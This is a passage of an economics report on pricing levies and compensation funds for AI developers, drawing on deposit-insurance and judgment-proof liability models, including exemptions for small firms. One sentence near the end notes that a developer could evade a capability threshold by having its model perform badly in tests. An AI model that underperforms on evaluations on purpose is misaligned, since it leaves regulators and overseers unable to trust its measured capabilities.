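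The rest of the loading covers uncertainty about the risk itself. Suppose half the experts a fund consults put the yearly risk for each developer at 0.5% and the other half put it at 1.5%. The average is 1%, so the expected loss is still $800 million for each developer. But any error in that average applies to all ten developers, every year. If the pessimists are right, the fund needs $12 billion a year and collects $8 billion. A 25% loading would halve that gap, but if the optimists are right, developers would be paying two and a half times their expected losses. The right size for this loading depends on how far the public would rather overcharge developers than risk an empty fund, which economic theory does not settle.

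### How a premium can make a developer more careful

A levy can also change how carefully developers behave. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) modelled people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, and found that they are too willing to engage in risky activities and take too little care when they do.

The developer with $20 billion has the same problem. Suppose a precaution such as more thorough testing before release would cost $300 million a year and cut the chance of the $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

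| Expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer's loss of its own assets | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Flat levy | $800 million | $800 million | Nothing |
| Risk-based premium on the $80 billion excess | $800 million | $400 million | $400 million |

The precaution costs $300 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm, so society gains from it. The developer declines because it cannot lose more than its $20 billion, so the precaution saves it only $100 million. A flat levy makes the developer poorer but does not change its decision. A risk-based premium falls by $400 million if the developer takes the precaution. This raises the developer's total saving to $500 million, the same as society's, so it accepts.

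The liability rule also affects a developer's incentive to take the precaution. Under strict liability and without a premium, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $60 billion to lose. Under a negligence rule, $30 billion would be enough, because a developer that takes proper care isn't liable. Shavell proves more generally that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger reason to take care. However, a court has to know what proper care was, which is hard when the precaution is only a year old.

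### Minimum assets or compulsory insurance

Legislators could instead admit only developers with enough assets to pay for much of the harm they might cause. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compared this with compulsory insurance. An asset requirement keeps out the firms with the least to lose, but it does not make the others more careful.

An asset requirement also keeps out some firms whose work is worth the risk. In an example from Shavell's earlier paper, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of damage, but the expected damage is only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an operator who could pay the $100,000 and still make a profit. Shavell therefore finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full harm.

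Compulsory insurance admits anyone who can afford the premium. Shavell proves that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Requiring full cover can still exclude people who would benefit from an activity but cannot pay the premium in advance. He considers this less of a problem for firms, because they can borrow against future profits.

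That is reassuring for a well-funded laboratory, but less so for a developer with $1 billion in assets and the same 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Its premium would be $990 million a year. If investors refused to finance that, the project might not be worth its risk. But the research might also be valuable and mostly benefit people other than the investors, in which case the premium would stop something useful.

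Shavell also argues that financial requirements tend to do more harm than good when the possible victims are a firm's own customers. Customers who understand the danger will pay less for a risky product, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer. On this reasoning, an AI fund is easiest to justify for harm to outsiders, such as people who lose power when an AI-assisted attack shuts down the grid.

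These results assume that precautions make accidents less likely, but some precautions limit the damage instead. If a faster shutdown procedure would reduce the harm from $100 billion to $60 billion, the developer would still lose its entire $20 billion, so it has no financial reason to adopt the procedure. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, reworked Shavell's model for this kind of precaution and found that it could be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity entirely. A risk-based premium would still reward the shutdown procedure, because the fund's expected payout would fall from $800 million to $400 million.

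### When the fund cannot observe the precaution

If the fund cannot tell whether a developer has taken the precaution, it cannot offer a discount for it. The precaution would then cost the developer $300 million and save it only $100 million, so it declines, and the fund charges the full $800 million. This leaves the developer itself worse off, because its total expected cost is $1 billion a year instead of the $800 million it would be with the precaution and the discount. It would therefore pay up to $200 million a year for an inspection that could prove the precaution was in place.

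Inspections can work without catching every false claim to the discount. If developers who are caught only have to pay the full premium, the precaution is worth taking for a developer when inspectors catch more than half of false claims. If those caught also pay a $400 million fine, catching just over a quarter is enough. But a fine works only if the developer can pay it, so small developers would need more frequent inspections.

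Insurance can make people less careful when nobody can observe how much care they take. In Shavell's earlier model, people with full cover and a fixed premium take no care at all. A fund that pays only after the developer has spent its own assets avoids the worst of this, but Shavell's later paper identifies a subtler problem, that paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose.

In his example, which uses deliberately close numbers, someone with assets of 50 might cause harm of 100, and a precaution costing 2.49 would reduce the chance from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the precaution reduces the person's expected loss by 5% of 50, or 2.5, so it is just worthwhile. If compulsory insurance reduces the person's assets to about 46, the saving falls to 2.3, and the person stops taking the precaution. The effect is trivial for the $20 billion developer, which would still have $19.2 billion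 at stake after paying its premium, but the $1 billion developer would have $10 million left.

Funds often base their charges on something easy to measure rather than on risk. The American government based its indemnity fee for nuclear operators on each plant's maximum power output. Trout argues that the fee could have influenced only the size of a plant, because running the plant more safely did not lower the fee. A levy on training compute would have the same weakness.

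Insurers choose whom to cover and at what price. They can also monitor their customers and, as Trout notes, refuse to pay claims when a customer has broken the terms of its policy. An AI fund should be wary of refusing claims, because that would punish victims who had no part in the breach. It could pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, unless the developer was bankrupt.

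Charging some firms more than others is also politically difficult. Pennacchi quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without being accused of unfairness. Investors routinely make such distinctions. An agency that charged one AI laboratory twice as much as its rival would have to defend the decision in public, probably using confidential test results.

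### When developers know more than the fund

A fund could try to make developers reveal their own risk by offering them a choice of contracts. *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* (Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor, 1992) examined whether a deposit insurer could do this by offering lower premiums to banks that reported more capital. It found that an insurer generally cannot charge each bank a fair, risk-based price in a competitive market where banks have private information and receive no subsidy through their deposits. The exception is an insurer that is less risk-averse than anyone else in the economy.

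In a simplified example, a careful AI developer has a 0.5% chance of causing an $80 billion claim, and a reckless one has a 1% chance. Their fair premiums are $400 million and $800 million, but the fund cannot tell them apart. To attract only the careful developer, it offers the lower rate to anyone who posts $20 billion of security. This leaves the fund with $60 billion at risk, so the careful developer pays a $300 million premium and expects to lose $100 million of its security, for a total of $400 million.

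The reckless developer can take the same offer. It pays the same $300 million and expects to lose $200 million of its security, so its expected cost is $500 million instead of the $800 million it ought to pay. A larger security narrows the gap, but only one of $80 billion closes it, and a security that large leaves the fund with nothing to insure.

To separate the two, the fund needs something valuable that it can withhold, such as a subsidy or a profitable licence. AI developers that earn large profits in a protected market might accept strict conditions to stay in it, while developers with thin margins in a crowded market have less to lose. The result is therefore less discouraging for an industry with a few very profitable firms than for one with many struggling ones. The result also depends on the assumption that the fund cannot inspect its members, which strengthens the case for paying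 for good inspections.

### A guarantee as an option

Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, found a way to price a guarantee from the value of the firm behind it. He treated deposit insurance as a put option, a contract that lets its owner sell something at a price fixed in advance. For example, someone who owns a share worth $100 and the right to sell it for $95 can lose at most $5, apart from what the option cost. Whoever sold the option bears any further fall. A deposit insurer is in the position of that seller. If a bank owes depositors D and its assets are worth A when the debt falls due, the insurer pays:

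max(0, D − A)

It pays any shortfall and otherwise pays nothing. Economists could already price such options with the Black–Scholes formula, which uses the value of the underlying asset, how much that value fluctuates and how long the contract lasts.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and owes depositors $95 billion in today's money. If the value of its assets fluctuates by about 5% a year, a one-year guarantee of the deposits is worth about $390 million. If it fluctuates by about 10%, the guarantee is worth about $1.9 billion, almost five times as much, because the insurer covers the larger losses while shareholders keep the larger gains. A flat levy set at the lower figure would therefore give the bank a strong reason to take more risk.

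*Pricing Deposit Insurance in the UK* (1995) estimated the value of deposit insurance for eight large British banks and found that it depends crucially on when the authorities close a troubled bank. An insurer that can act early pays for smaller shortfalls. The equivalent for an AI fund would be a regulator with the power to withdraw a dangerous model before the damage spreads.

Researchers have used Merton's method in at least one young industry. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. To the researchers' knowledge, there was no earlier estimate of what insuring them would cost. But a stablecoin issuer, like a bank, owes a known amount backed by assets with market prices, whereas an AI developer's liability is unknown until a disaster happens and then appears all at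 once. The standard formula assumes that values move smoothly, so a developer's share price could stay steady for years and reveal almost nothing about its chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Should the premium depend on the size of the fund?

Many deposit insurers raise premiums when their fund falls below a target and lower them when it recovers. Pennacchi considers this a mistake, because a fair premium depends on future losses, not on the past premiums and losses that determine the fund's balance. Suppose five AI developers each pay $800 million a year until a claim empties the fund and puts one of them out of business. If the law requires the fund to be rebuilt to $40 billion in five years, the four survivors each owe $2 billion a year, although none has become riskier.

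In good times, premiums fall. American law prohibited charges for banks in the lowest risk category when the fund was above its target, so the vast majority of banks paid nothing between 1996 and 2006. Premiums that rise in recessions and fall in booms also make the economic cycle worse, because banks pay the most when they can least afford it. Pennacchi would either abolish the fund, with the Treasury keeping the profits and covering the losses, or pay outside investors to bear the risk of topping it up.

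His argument relies on a government that will always pay insured depositors. Without one, the size of the fund matters a great deal. *The Implied Bank Insurance Fund Under Credit Risk* observes that standard option models ignore the possibility that the insurer will default. It divides the value of the guarantee into a part backed by money in the fund and a part that depends on finding more money later. A developer should not pay the full price for a guarantee that might cover only half of a claim, and victims need to know how much of the guarantee is funded. An AI fund without a state guarantee would therefore need a target, but the target should determine how much capital the fund raises, not whether a dangerous developer pays a premium in a given year.

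As a compromise, Shaffer (1997), in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, proposes keeping premiums steady and letting the fund rise and fall, with the government lending to it in bad years and collecting repayment from later premiums. Using figures for 1995, he estimates that fluctuating premiums would cost American banks at least $1.2 billion a year, because investors want higher returns from firms with less predictable profits. He suggests basing the rate on average losses over about 50 years to keep it accurate in the long run. An AI fund has no such average, so it could charge a steady rate but would need another basis for setting it.

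### Collecting before or after the loss

If five developers each pay $800 million a year into a pre-funded scheme, it will take twenty years, ignoring interest, to build up the $80 billion needed to cover one claim. If each developer has a 1% yearly risk of a claim, there is a 63% chance of a claim before then. The scheme therefore needs borrowed money or some other guarantee from its first day.

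Post-event assessment avoids the wait, but the developer that caused the disaster escapes the assessment because it has already spent everything it had. The other four owe $20 billion each. Over many years, each developer would expect to pay about $800 million a year for its rivals' disasters, the same as the fair premium, but its own care doesn't affect that amount. The $300 million precaution again saves it only $100 million, so it doesn't take the precaution.

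The precaution would, however, save its four rivals $100 million each. Together they have good reason to insist on it, or even to pay for it, which supports Friedman's argument that shared liability would make developers watch one another. Shaffer doubted that this could work among more than 9,000 American banks. Mutual monitoring is more plausible among five laboratories, although each rival would prefer to leave the work to the other three.

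The more serious problem is that the survivors might be unable or unwilling to pay. If they also have $20 billion each, the assessment takes everything they own. They may also persuade politicians to excuse them. Pennacchi describes how surviving American savings institutions argued in the 1980s that they should not pay for the recklessness of those that had failed. Congress partly agreed, and taxpayers bore $124 billion of the cost and the industry $29 billion.

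One advantage of post-event assessment for AI is that the fund can divide a known loss without first estimating its probability. A scheme could also charge risk-based premiums in advance and use assessments only for losses that exceed the fund. Members could back their share of the assessment with standby letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if they do not. The banks would charge for this, and riskier developers would probably pay more.

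### Applying the models to AI

The worked example assumes that everyone knows the risk is 1% and that the precaution halves it. Nobody knows either figure for a real AI developer, and a fund would learn slowly from experience. A fund with five members would have a 61% chance of going ten years without a claim if the yearly risk were 1% for each developer, and a 95% chance if it were 0.1%. Ten years without a claim would therefore barely distinguish between the two risks, although the fair premiums differ by a factor of ten.

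Surveys of experts, such as the one Trout proposes, could provide a starting estimate. A rough estimate may be good enough to encourage care but still leave the fund insolvent. In the example, any discount above $200 million would persuade the developer to take the precaution. If the fund wrongly believed that the risk was 0.6%, falling to 0.3% with the precaution, it would offer a discount of $240 million and the developer would accept. But the fund would then collect only $240 million a year to cover expected claims of $400 million. The fund also has to know which precautions work, because a discount for a useless one would be worse than a flat levy.

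Some losses would exceed any fund. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI with nuclear power, where American law caps liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry. They point out that the cap does not limit the harm. Capping an AI fund's payouts would keep its commitments affordable, but it could also weaken developers' incentive to take care. If the fund paid no more than $30 billion, taking the precaution would cut the developer's premium from $300 million to $150 million. With the $100 million saving on its own assets, the developer would save $250 million, less than the precaution's $300 million cost, so it would take the precaution only if the cap exceeded $40 billion. Alternatively, the government could charge developers for the harm above the cap and keep the money, in return for dealing with the consequences.

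A state backstop could pay for losses above the cap, and Trout argues that governments carry this risk anyway, because they cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster. But a free guarantee is a subsidy, and it can distort the market prices that might otherwise help to set the charge. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, options that insured investors against a crash in the shares of the whole banking sector became unusually cheap compared with options on individual banks. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) presents evidence that this happened because investors expected a government rescue. Investors might similarly underprice the risk of a disaster affecting the whole AI industry if they expected the state to step in.

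The state should therefore charge for its guarantee. Pennacchi approves of a 2008 British scheme that charged each bank a fixed fee plus the market price of insuring its debt. This would be difficult to copy for AI because the price of insuring a technology company's debt mostly reflects ordinary business risks, such as falling sales.

Money cannot compensate people for their own deaths, and after human extinction there would be nobody to pay. A charge collected in advance could still discourage a developer from taking such a risk, but someone would have to put a price on the harm. If the harm is valued at $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and charging that much would amount to a ban for most developers. If the chance is 0.001%, the charge falls to $100 million, which a large laboratory could easily afford. The evidence is too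 thin to choose between those probabilities, so the charge is a poor main defence. Shavell suggests direct safety regulation and criminal penalties as alternatives, and both can restrain a firm that has no money. But they also require a regulator that understands the danger, and a developer that follows every rule still pays nothing for the remaining risk, which is a reason to charge a levy as well.

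## Economic models of exempting new or small developers

An exempt developer doesn't pay for the risk it adds, so someone else has to. Suppose a fund has five established members, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that costs the fund $10 billion, beyond what the developer can pay. Suppose also that premiums cover only expected losses, with no loading. The expected cost is $500 million a year, which the five members share equally. The fund holds $5 billion against $50 billion of exposure, so its reserve ratio is 10%. A sixth developer then enters with $100 million in revenue and a 2% chance a year of causing the same loss. It adds $200 million a year to the expected cost, twice as much as each established member.

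### What free-riding can mean

Critics who call this entrant a free-rider may mean that incumbents are subsidizing it, that its arrival dilutes the fund, that it is too dangerous to be in business at all, or that its exemption tempts other developers to restructure so that they qualify too. A payment that solves one of these problems may not solve the others.

The subsidy is the easiest to measure. Under a covered exemption, the incumbents' bill rises from $500 million a year to $700 million, or from $100 million each to $140 million. A levy proportional to revenue has almost the same effect, even if nobody has voted for an exemption. If each incumbent earns $20 billion, a levy that raises $700 million takes about 0.7% of revenue, and the entrant pays about $700,000 towards an expected cost of $200 million.

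The entrant dilutes the existing fund by adding $10 billion of exposure, which lowers the reserve ratio to 8.3%. An entry payment of $1 billion would restore the ratio. The full premium of $200 million a year would not, because claims use up that money on average. An entry payment without a yearly premium would restore the ratio immediately but cover only five years of the entrant's expected claims.

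The reserve ratio also understates how much the entrant weakens the fund, because it doesn't account for how likely each loss is. The fund held ten years' worth of expected losses before the entrant arrived and holds about seven afterwards. It would need another $2 billion to get back to ten. A single claim would empty the fund, and the chance of at least one claim in a given year rises from 4.9% to 6.8% if the risks are independent.

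Excessive entry harms society as a whole, not only the incumbents. Suppose the new developer's work is worth $50 million a year to its investors and customers combined, after ordinary costs, but causes $200 million a year of expected harm. Society would be better off without this developer, yet an exemption lets it enter when a full premium would have kept it out. The exemption is also worth most to the most dangerous firms, because they would otherwise pay the highest premiums. It saves this entrant $200 million a year but would save a rival with a 0.2% risk only $20 million.

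Shavell's model suggests that a developer with little to lose might enter even without a fund. A covered exemption makes entry more attractive only if customers or investors are more willing to deal with a developer because the fund backs it.

Threshold distortion affects developers that are already in the market. Suppose the law exempts anyone with less than $500 million in revenue and charges everyone else $100 million a year. A developer with a 20 percent profit margin before the levy makes about $100 million just below the threshold and nothing just above it. It needs $1 billion in revenue to make $100 million again, so it has no reason to choose any size in between. It could also avoid the levy by splitting up or moving risky work to an exempt affiliate. Counting affiliates' revenue together, as New York does, blocks the simplest form of this avoidance, though a contract with a nominally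 independent company might have much the same effect.

### What each treatment would cost

The table prices the main ways of treating the entrant.

| Treatment | What the entrant pays | Expected yearly cost left to the incumbents | Reserve ratio on entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered exemption | Nothing | $700 million | 8.3% |
| Levy on revenue | About $700,000 a year | $699 million | 8.3% |
| Reduced charge, at a quarter of the premium | $50 million a year | $650 million | 8.3% |
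| Deferred charge, for three years | Nothing at first, then $600 million in arrears | $700 million until it pays | 8.3% |
| Full risk-based premium | $200 million a year | $500 million | 8.3% |
| Entry payment and full premium | $1 billion, then $200 million a year | $500 million | 10% |
| Security of $500 million, with a premium on the rest | $190 million a year, plus the cost of the security | $500 million | 8.4% |
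| Cover limited to $500 million | $10 million a year | $500 million | 9.9% |
| Uncovered exemption | Nothing | $500 million | 10% |

Revenue is a poor measure of what a young AI company can pay, so the full premium is not necessarily unreasonable even though it is twice the entrant's revenue. A company that has raised $5 billion from investors could pay $200 million a year for a long time before its first profitable product.

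Deferring the charge is safer for the fund if the entrant grows quickly. But this entrant has a 5.9% chance of causing the disaster within the three years, before it has paid anything. It could also go out of business for ordinary reasons, leaving the fund unable to collect the deferred charge.

Limited cover costs much less because the fund pays only a small part of a large loss. For $10 million a year, a tenth of the entrant's revenue, the fund would pay victims $500 million of a $10 billion loss. Like the uncovered exemption, limited cover protects the fund at the victims' expense.

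### When an exemption does little harm

The subsidy is smaller when the entrant's risk is lower. If the chance of the $10 billion loss were 0.01% a year instead of 2%, the entrant would add $1 million to the expected cost, or $200,000 for each incumbent. Assessing the entrant's risk and collecting the money could easily cost more than that.

A different developer might have a 2% annual chance of causing a $50 million loss and no way of causing a larger one. It also adds $1 million a year in expected losses, but exempting it is much safer because the fund could pay the whole claim and still have $4.95 billion left. If the developer with the 0.01% chance of a loss actually had a 1% chance, the incumbents would unknowingly be subsidizing it by $100 million a year, and one claim would still empty the fund.

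Exempting many developers can be expensive even if each one poses little risk. If 200 exempt developers each had a 2% chance per year of causing a $50 million loss, they would cost the fund an average of $200 million a year, the same as the original entrant. The fund could plan for about four such claims a year, but incumbents would still pay the same amount. A legislator therefore needs to know how many developers an exemption would cover as well as how dangerous each one is.

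### When the cost of collection justifies an exemption

Assessing a developer and collecting its levy involve fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small firms. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modelled a regulator that taxes harmful activity when collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the regulator. Firms in the model differ in their access to a scarce resource, such as managerial talent. Brock and Evans found that tiering, which means treating small firms more lightly, can make some people better off and nobody worse off if compliance is relatively cheaper for large firms.

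That result depends on what the government can observe. Kaplow (2017) notes in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that Brock and Evans assume the government can tell what type of firm it is dealing with. An AI fund would have trouble doing this with a new entrant.

A simpler calculation comes from the legal scholar Bradford (2004), in *Does Size Matter?*, who compares the costs and benefits of applying a rule to firms of different sizes. If F is the fixed cost of applying the rule to one firm, a is the extra cost per unit of size and b is the benefit per unit of size, the rule should exempt any firm smaller than:

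F / (b − a)

For a levy, it is sensible to measure a developer's size by its expected yearly cost to the fund. Suppose assessing a developer costs $2 million a year plus five cents per dollar of that expected cost, and that charging developers makes them more careful, which produces 25 cents of benefit per dollar. The benefit then exceeds the cost of assessment only above a cutoff of $2 million divided by 0.20, or $10 million a year. A developer with a 0.1% chance of causing the $10 billion loss would be at the cutoff, and the entrant's expected cost is twenty times the cutoff.

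The premium itself does not count as a cost in this calculation, because it only transfers money from the developer to the fund. Struggling to pay a $200 million premium therefore doesn't justify exempting a newcomer on these grounds unless the newcomer is also expensive to assess. High assessment costs may be a reason to bill small developers by a rough formula rather than exempt them, as long as the formula doesn't undercharge the dangerous ones.

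Exemptions also have costs. Bradford points out that the regulator has to police the boundary, firms have to work out which side of it they are on, and outsiders may need to know who is exempt. Including these costs lowers the cutoff and can remove the case for any exemption. He also rejects the argument that a rule should exempt firms it would otherwise put out of business. A firm should close if the benefit of regulating it exceeds the total cost, including the cost of closing it.

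Small firms may have cheaper options than paying the full cost of compliance or closing. In one of Bradford's examples, five small firms would each pay 100 to comply and produce a benefit of only 90, which favors an exemption if they must comply separately. If they can instead merge for 50 and comply as a single firm for 350, the total cost is 400 and the benefit is 450, so the rule is worthwhile. Small AI developers might get part of that saving without merging by sharing an auditor. Joining together would not by itself lower their premiums, since their total risk would still be the sum of their individual risks.

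A fund could also let a newcomer pay to avoid a detailed assessment. Mungan (2010), in *Welfare Enhancing Regulation Exemptions*, argues that selling exemptions at suitable prices can help when penalties deter capable firms too much and less capable ones too little. An AI fund might offer a standard premium to any entrant that declined an inspection of its models. Reckless developers would be especially likely to accept, so the premium would have to be high enough to cover their risks.

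### When exempt work replaces regulated work

Bradford's formula treats a firm's size as fixed, but an exemption can move customers from developers that pay the levy to exempt ones. In the example, the incumbents cause half a cent of expected loss for every dollar they earn, and the entrant causes two dollars. If risk grew in proportion to sales, each dollar of business that moved to the entrant would cause 400 times as much expected loss as before.

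Australia's Productivity Commission, in *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, uses a hypothetical industry to illustrate the problem. Small firms produce 30% of its output. A rule applied equally to all firms produces a net loss of $1.50 on each unit from small firms and a net gain of $7.75 on each unit from large ones. A lighter rule for small firms turns their loss into a gain of 70 cents. But if customers readily switch to them, their share grows to 40%, and the overall benefit falls slightly, from $4.48 a unit to $4.43, because more of the output now comes from firms where the rule achieves little.

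If customers rarely switch, however, the lighter rule is a clear improvement. In a version of the example where the small firms' share barely changes, the benefit rises from $3.98 a unit to $5.00. This may be the case for a start-up whose model reads X-rays for rural clinics, because it takes little business from the large laboratories. But a start-up that sells a cheaper general-purpose assistant competes with them directly, so exempting it is more likely to shift business away from the firms that pay the levy.

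Kaplow provides the fullest analysis of exemptions based on output. In his model, firms differ in efficiency, which the government cannot observe. Each unit they produce harms outsiders, and regulation reduces that harm but does not eliminate it. Firms that produce no more than a set quantity are exempt. The others must comply, which involves a fixed cost and a cost per unit. The most efficient firms produce more than the threshold and comply, moderately efficient firms produce exactly the threshold quantity, and the least efficient produce less.

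Raising the threshold persuades some regulated firms to cut their output and become exempt. Their remaining output is more harmful per unit, but there is less of it. The change in harm from one such firm is:

(h_N × q_E) − (h_R × q_R)

Here h_N and h_R are the harm per unit without and with regulation, q_E is the exempt quantity, and q_R is the quantity the firm produced under regulation. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units that each cause $1 of harm, then cuts output to 40 units to escape the rule. If each unregulated unit causes $2 of harm, total harm falls from $100 to $80. If each causes $3, total harm rises to $120. Shrinking to avoid regulation can therefore be good for society, contrary to the usual assumption.

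The model also weakens the argument that expensive regulation justifies generous exemptions. A firm that is only just willing to shrink to qualify for an exemption saves as much in compliance costs as it loses in profit on the sales it gives up. These amounts also cancel out for society, so the only net effect of the firm's shrinking is the change in harm. Higher compliance costs change which firms are at that point, so they can still raise or lower the best threshold. If unregulated output is harmful enough, it is best to have no exemption, however much compliance costs.

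The effects of exempting small AI developers depend heavily on whether a developer poses less risk when it sells less. In Kaplow's model it does, because harm is proportional to output. That may be realistic for everyday errors, which become more common as more people use a system. But a developer that halves its sales to stay under a revenue threshold and avoid the levy may still have the same model on its servers, so the risk of someone stealing it and using it in an attack would be no lower.

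Kaplow then considers combining regulation with taxes. If exempt and regulated output are each taxed by the amount of harm they cause, firms that are free to accept or decline regulation will make the choice that is best for society. An AI fund could approximate this by charging every developer for its expected harm, with lower premiums for those that adopt proven safeguards.

A tax on exempt firms alone works less well, and Kaplow finds that it should often be lower than the harm they cause. A tax equal to that harm would push too much production to regulated firms, whose remaining harm is untaxed. Charging newcomers in full while undercharging established developers could therefore also do damage, by pushing too much business to the established developers.

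### Entrants that benefit everyone else

A new developer may also benefit people other than its investors. Suppose the entrant discovers a testing method that cuts each incumbent's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. This lowers the fund's expected cost by $250 million, while the entrant adds $200 million, so the incumbents would gain even if the entrant paid nothing. If the method cut their risk only to 0.9%, the saving would be $50 million, and exempting the entrant would leave them worse off. Trout gives such spillovers as one reason why AI developers invest too little in safety research. The spillovers also justify some support for a newcomer that does this research well.

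More competition could lower prices, but the entrant's revenue may overstate the benefit. If $80 million of its $100 million in revenue comes from customers who would otherwise have bought something similar from an incumbent, most of its revenue was taken from incumbents. The Productivity Commission notes that losing small firms doesn't always weaken competition, because a few large rivals may be enough, and competition law can deal with those that abuse their position. Kaplow deliberately leaves competition policy out of his model, so his results don't show whether five frontier developers are enough.

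Even where these benefits are real, an exemption is a poor way to pay for them. It gives this entrant $200 million a year whether or not it discovers anything, but would give a much safer entrant only $20 million even if that entrant made the discovery. A research prize can depend on the result, and incumbents would have a reason to help fund it because their own premiums would fall.

Legislators might instead let an agency exempt promising entrants case by case. *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* (Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues) finds that such discretion can improve an otherwise inflexible rule, and may even reduce pollution by shifting pollution control to firms that can do it more cheaply. But these results depend on a regulator that is fully informed, benevolent and unconstrained in its choices. An agency would have trouble telling which of a dozen start-ups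 promising AI safety breakthroughs deserved an exemption.

### Relief by size, age or capability

The Bradford analysis suggests measuring a firm's size by whatever increases the rule's benefits. For pollution controls, that is the amount of pollution, although sales can substitute if they closely track it. For a compensation fund, it is the expected loss. Revenue is a poor substitute for expected loss in the example, because each incumbent earns 200 times as much as the entrant but is half as likely to cause a disaster.

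Relief based on a company's age avoids one fault of a revenue threshold, because a developer can't extend the relief by staying small. But it helps well-funded entrants as much as struggling ones. A three-year covered exemption for the entrant would cost the incumbents an expected $600 million. Established developers would also have an incentive to start new companies, though a law could limit this by counting the age of the parent company or of the team's previous venture. A newcomer might also rush out a risky release before the exemption ended.

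Relief based on capability would exempt developers whose models cannot cause a large loss. Of the possible criteria, capability is the closest to the risk the fund covers. It also gives developers who want to avoid the levy a reason to leave dangerous abilities out of their models, which reduces that risk, whereas a revenue threshold encourages them to hold down revenue, which may reduce it very little.

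A developer could also stay under a capability threshold by making its model perform badly in tests, or by choosing tests that miss its most dangerous abilities. The fund would need evaluators that the developer did not choose, and they might cost more than a small developer's premium.

Bradford suggests that an exemption can combine several measures, for example by applying only to small firms in small markets. An AI fund could exempt a developer only if it had low revenue and its models were well below a capability limit. The original entrant would fail that test despite being small. The X-ray start-up would probably pass after a quick check of its model, without a full assessment.

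### A cliff or a gradual phase-in

An exemption that ends suddenly creates the gap described above, between $500 million and $1 billion in revenue. Phasing in the charge narrows or removes that gap. Suppose the charge rises evenly from zero at $500 million in revenue to $100 million at $1.5 billion. The developer then pays ten cents of each extra dollar of revenue. If its profit margin is 20 cents on the dollar, it keeps half of its extra profit, so growth always raises its profit after the charge.

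The charge has to phase in over a wide enough range of revenue. If it rose from zero to $100 million between $500 million and $700 million in revenue, it would take 50 cents of each extra dollar and still discourage growth. For a developer with a 20% margin, the range has to be wider than $500 million so that the charge takes less than the 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar. Developers with thinner margins need a wider range.

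Data on American regulation suggest that mid-sized companies carry the heaviest burden. According to Fortune (2024), firms with around 500 employees spend about 47% more per employee on compliance than small firms and 18% more than large ones. Research from the Cato Institute attributes this kind of peak to fixed costs and to rules that spare small firms, and finds no sign that uneven enforcement explains it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* warns against ending relief before a growing firm is large enough to comply cheaply. Because these figures concern the cost of compliance, they support fees for paperwork and oversight that rise gradually better than they support discounts on charges for risk.

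Such discounts leave the fund short unless someone else pays the difference. Halfway through the longer phase-in, a developer with $1 billion in revenue and a 1% chance of causing the $10 billion loss pays $50 million of its $100 million premium, and the other members pay the rest. A government could instead cover the difference throughout the phase-in. The developer would still have to pay more if its risk increased, because otherwise the discount would remove its reason to be careful.

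Any exemption threshold will be partly guesswork. The Productivity Commission tested how sensitive the choice is, using a New South Wales payroll tax that exempted firms with payrolls of up to A$600,000. That threshold was right if public spending produced a return to society of 38.3% on the revenue raised, but at a return of 39.6% the right threshold was A$500,000. No government can measure the return that precisely, and an AI fund would know far less about its members' risks. For this reason, the commission suggests lighter requirements as an alternative to complete exemptions. A phase-in has a similar advantage, because a developer just above a badly chosen threshold would owe only a little.

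### Whether uncovered victims would really go unpaid

Under the rules, an exemption without coverage costs the incumbents nothing. But if the exempt entrant caused the $10 billion disaster, thousands of people would go uncompensated while a fund created for AI victims held $5 billion. Politicians would be under great pressure to pay them, from the fund or from taxes, even if the law excluded them.

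If there is a 75% chance that the government pays the victims in full, the exemption costs taxpayers an expected $150 million a year. If the government takes the money from the fund first, the incumbents lose reserves they built up against their own risks, and the people they might harm lose protection. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" to describe how an expected bailout limits a firm's potential losses and so weakens its reason to take care. Other businesses may respond in the same way. For example, a hospital that expects a rescue has less reason to buy insurance against AI-assisted attacks.

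A law could forbid the fund to pay for exempt developers, but a later legislature could quickly repeal the ban. The government could instead charge the entrant $150 million a year for the likely rescue. Limited cover might ease the pressure for a rescue after a moderate accident, but $500 million would do little to satisfy the victims of an accident that caused $10 billion in damage.

The promise not to pay is much easier to keep when the possible harm is small. Legislators are unlikely to intervene if an exempt start-up's scheduling software costs a haulage company $200,000. But a covered exemption for that start-up would also cost the fund very little, and its customers would know they were covered. Neither kind of exemption suits a developer that could cause a $10 billion loss. If neither its investors nor the government will pay for the risk, the remaining option is to stop it from building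 or releasing the model until the risk is lower.

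## The record of deposit insurance

Deposit insurers have had to decide how to treat new members since 1829, when New York created its Safety Fund. Each bank there needed its own charter from the state legislature and had to join the fund when it received or renewed one. Members paid 0.5% of their capital a year until they had paid 3%, and the fund repaid the creditors of failed members, including holders of their banknotes. A new bank therefore had full cover from its first day and paid its share over six years.

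Capital was a poor levy base because it is the money shareholders have put into a bank, while the fund guaranteed what the bank owed to everyone else. A bank with $100,000 of capital paid $3,000 in total, whether it owed $200,000 or $400,000.

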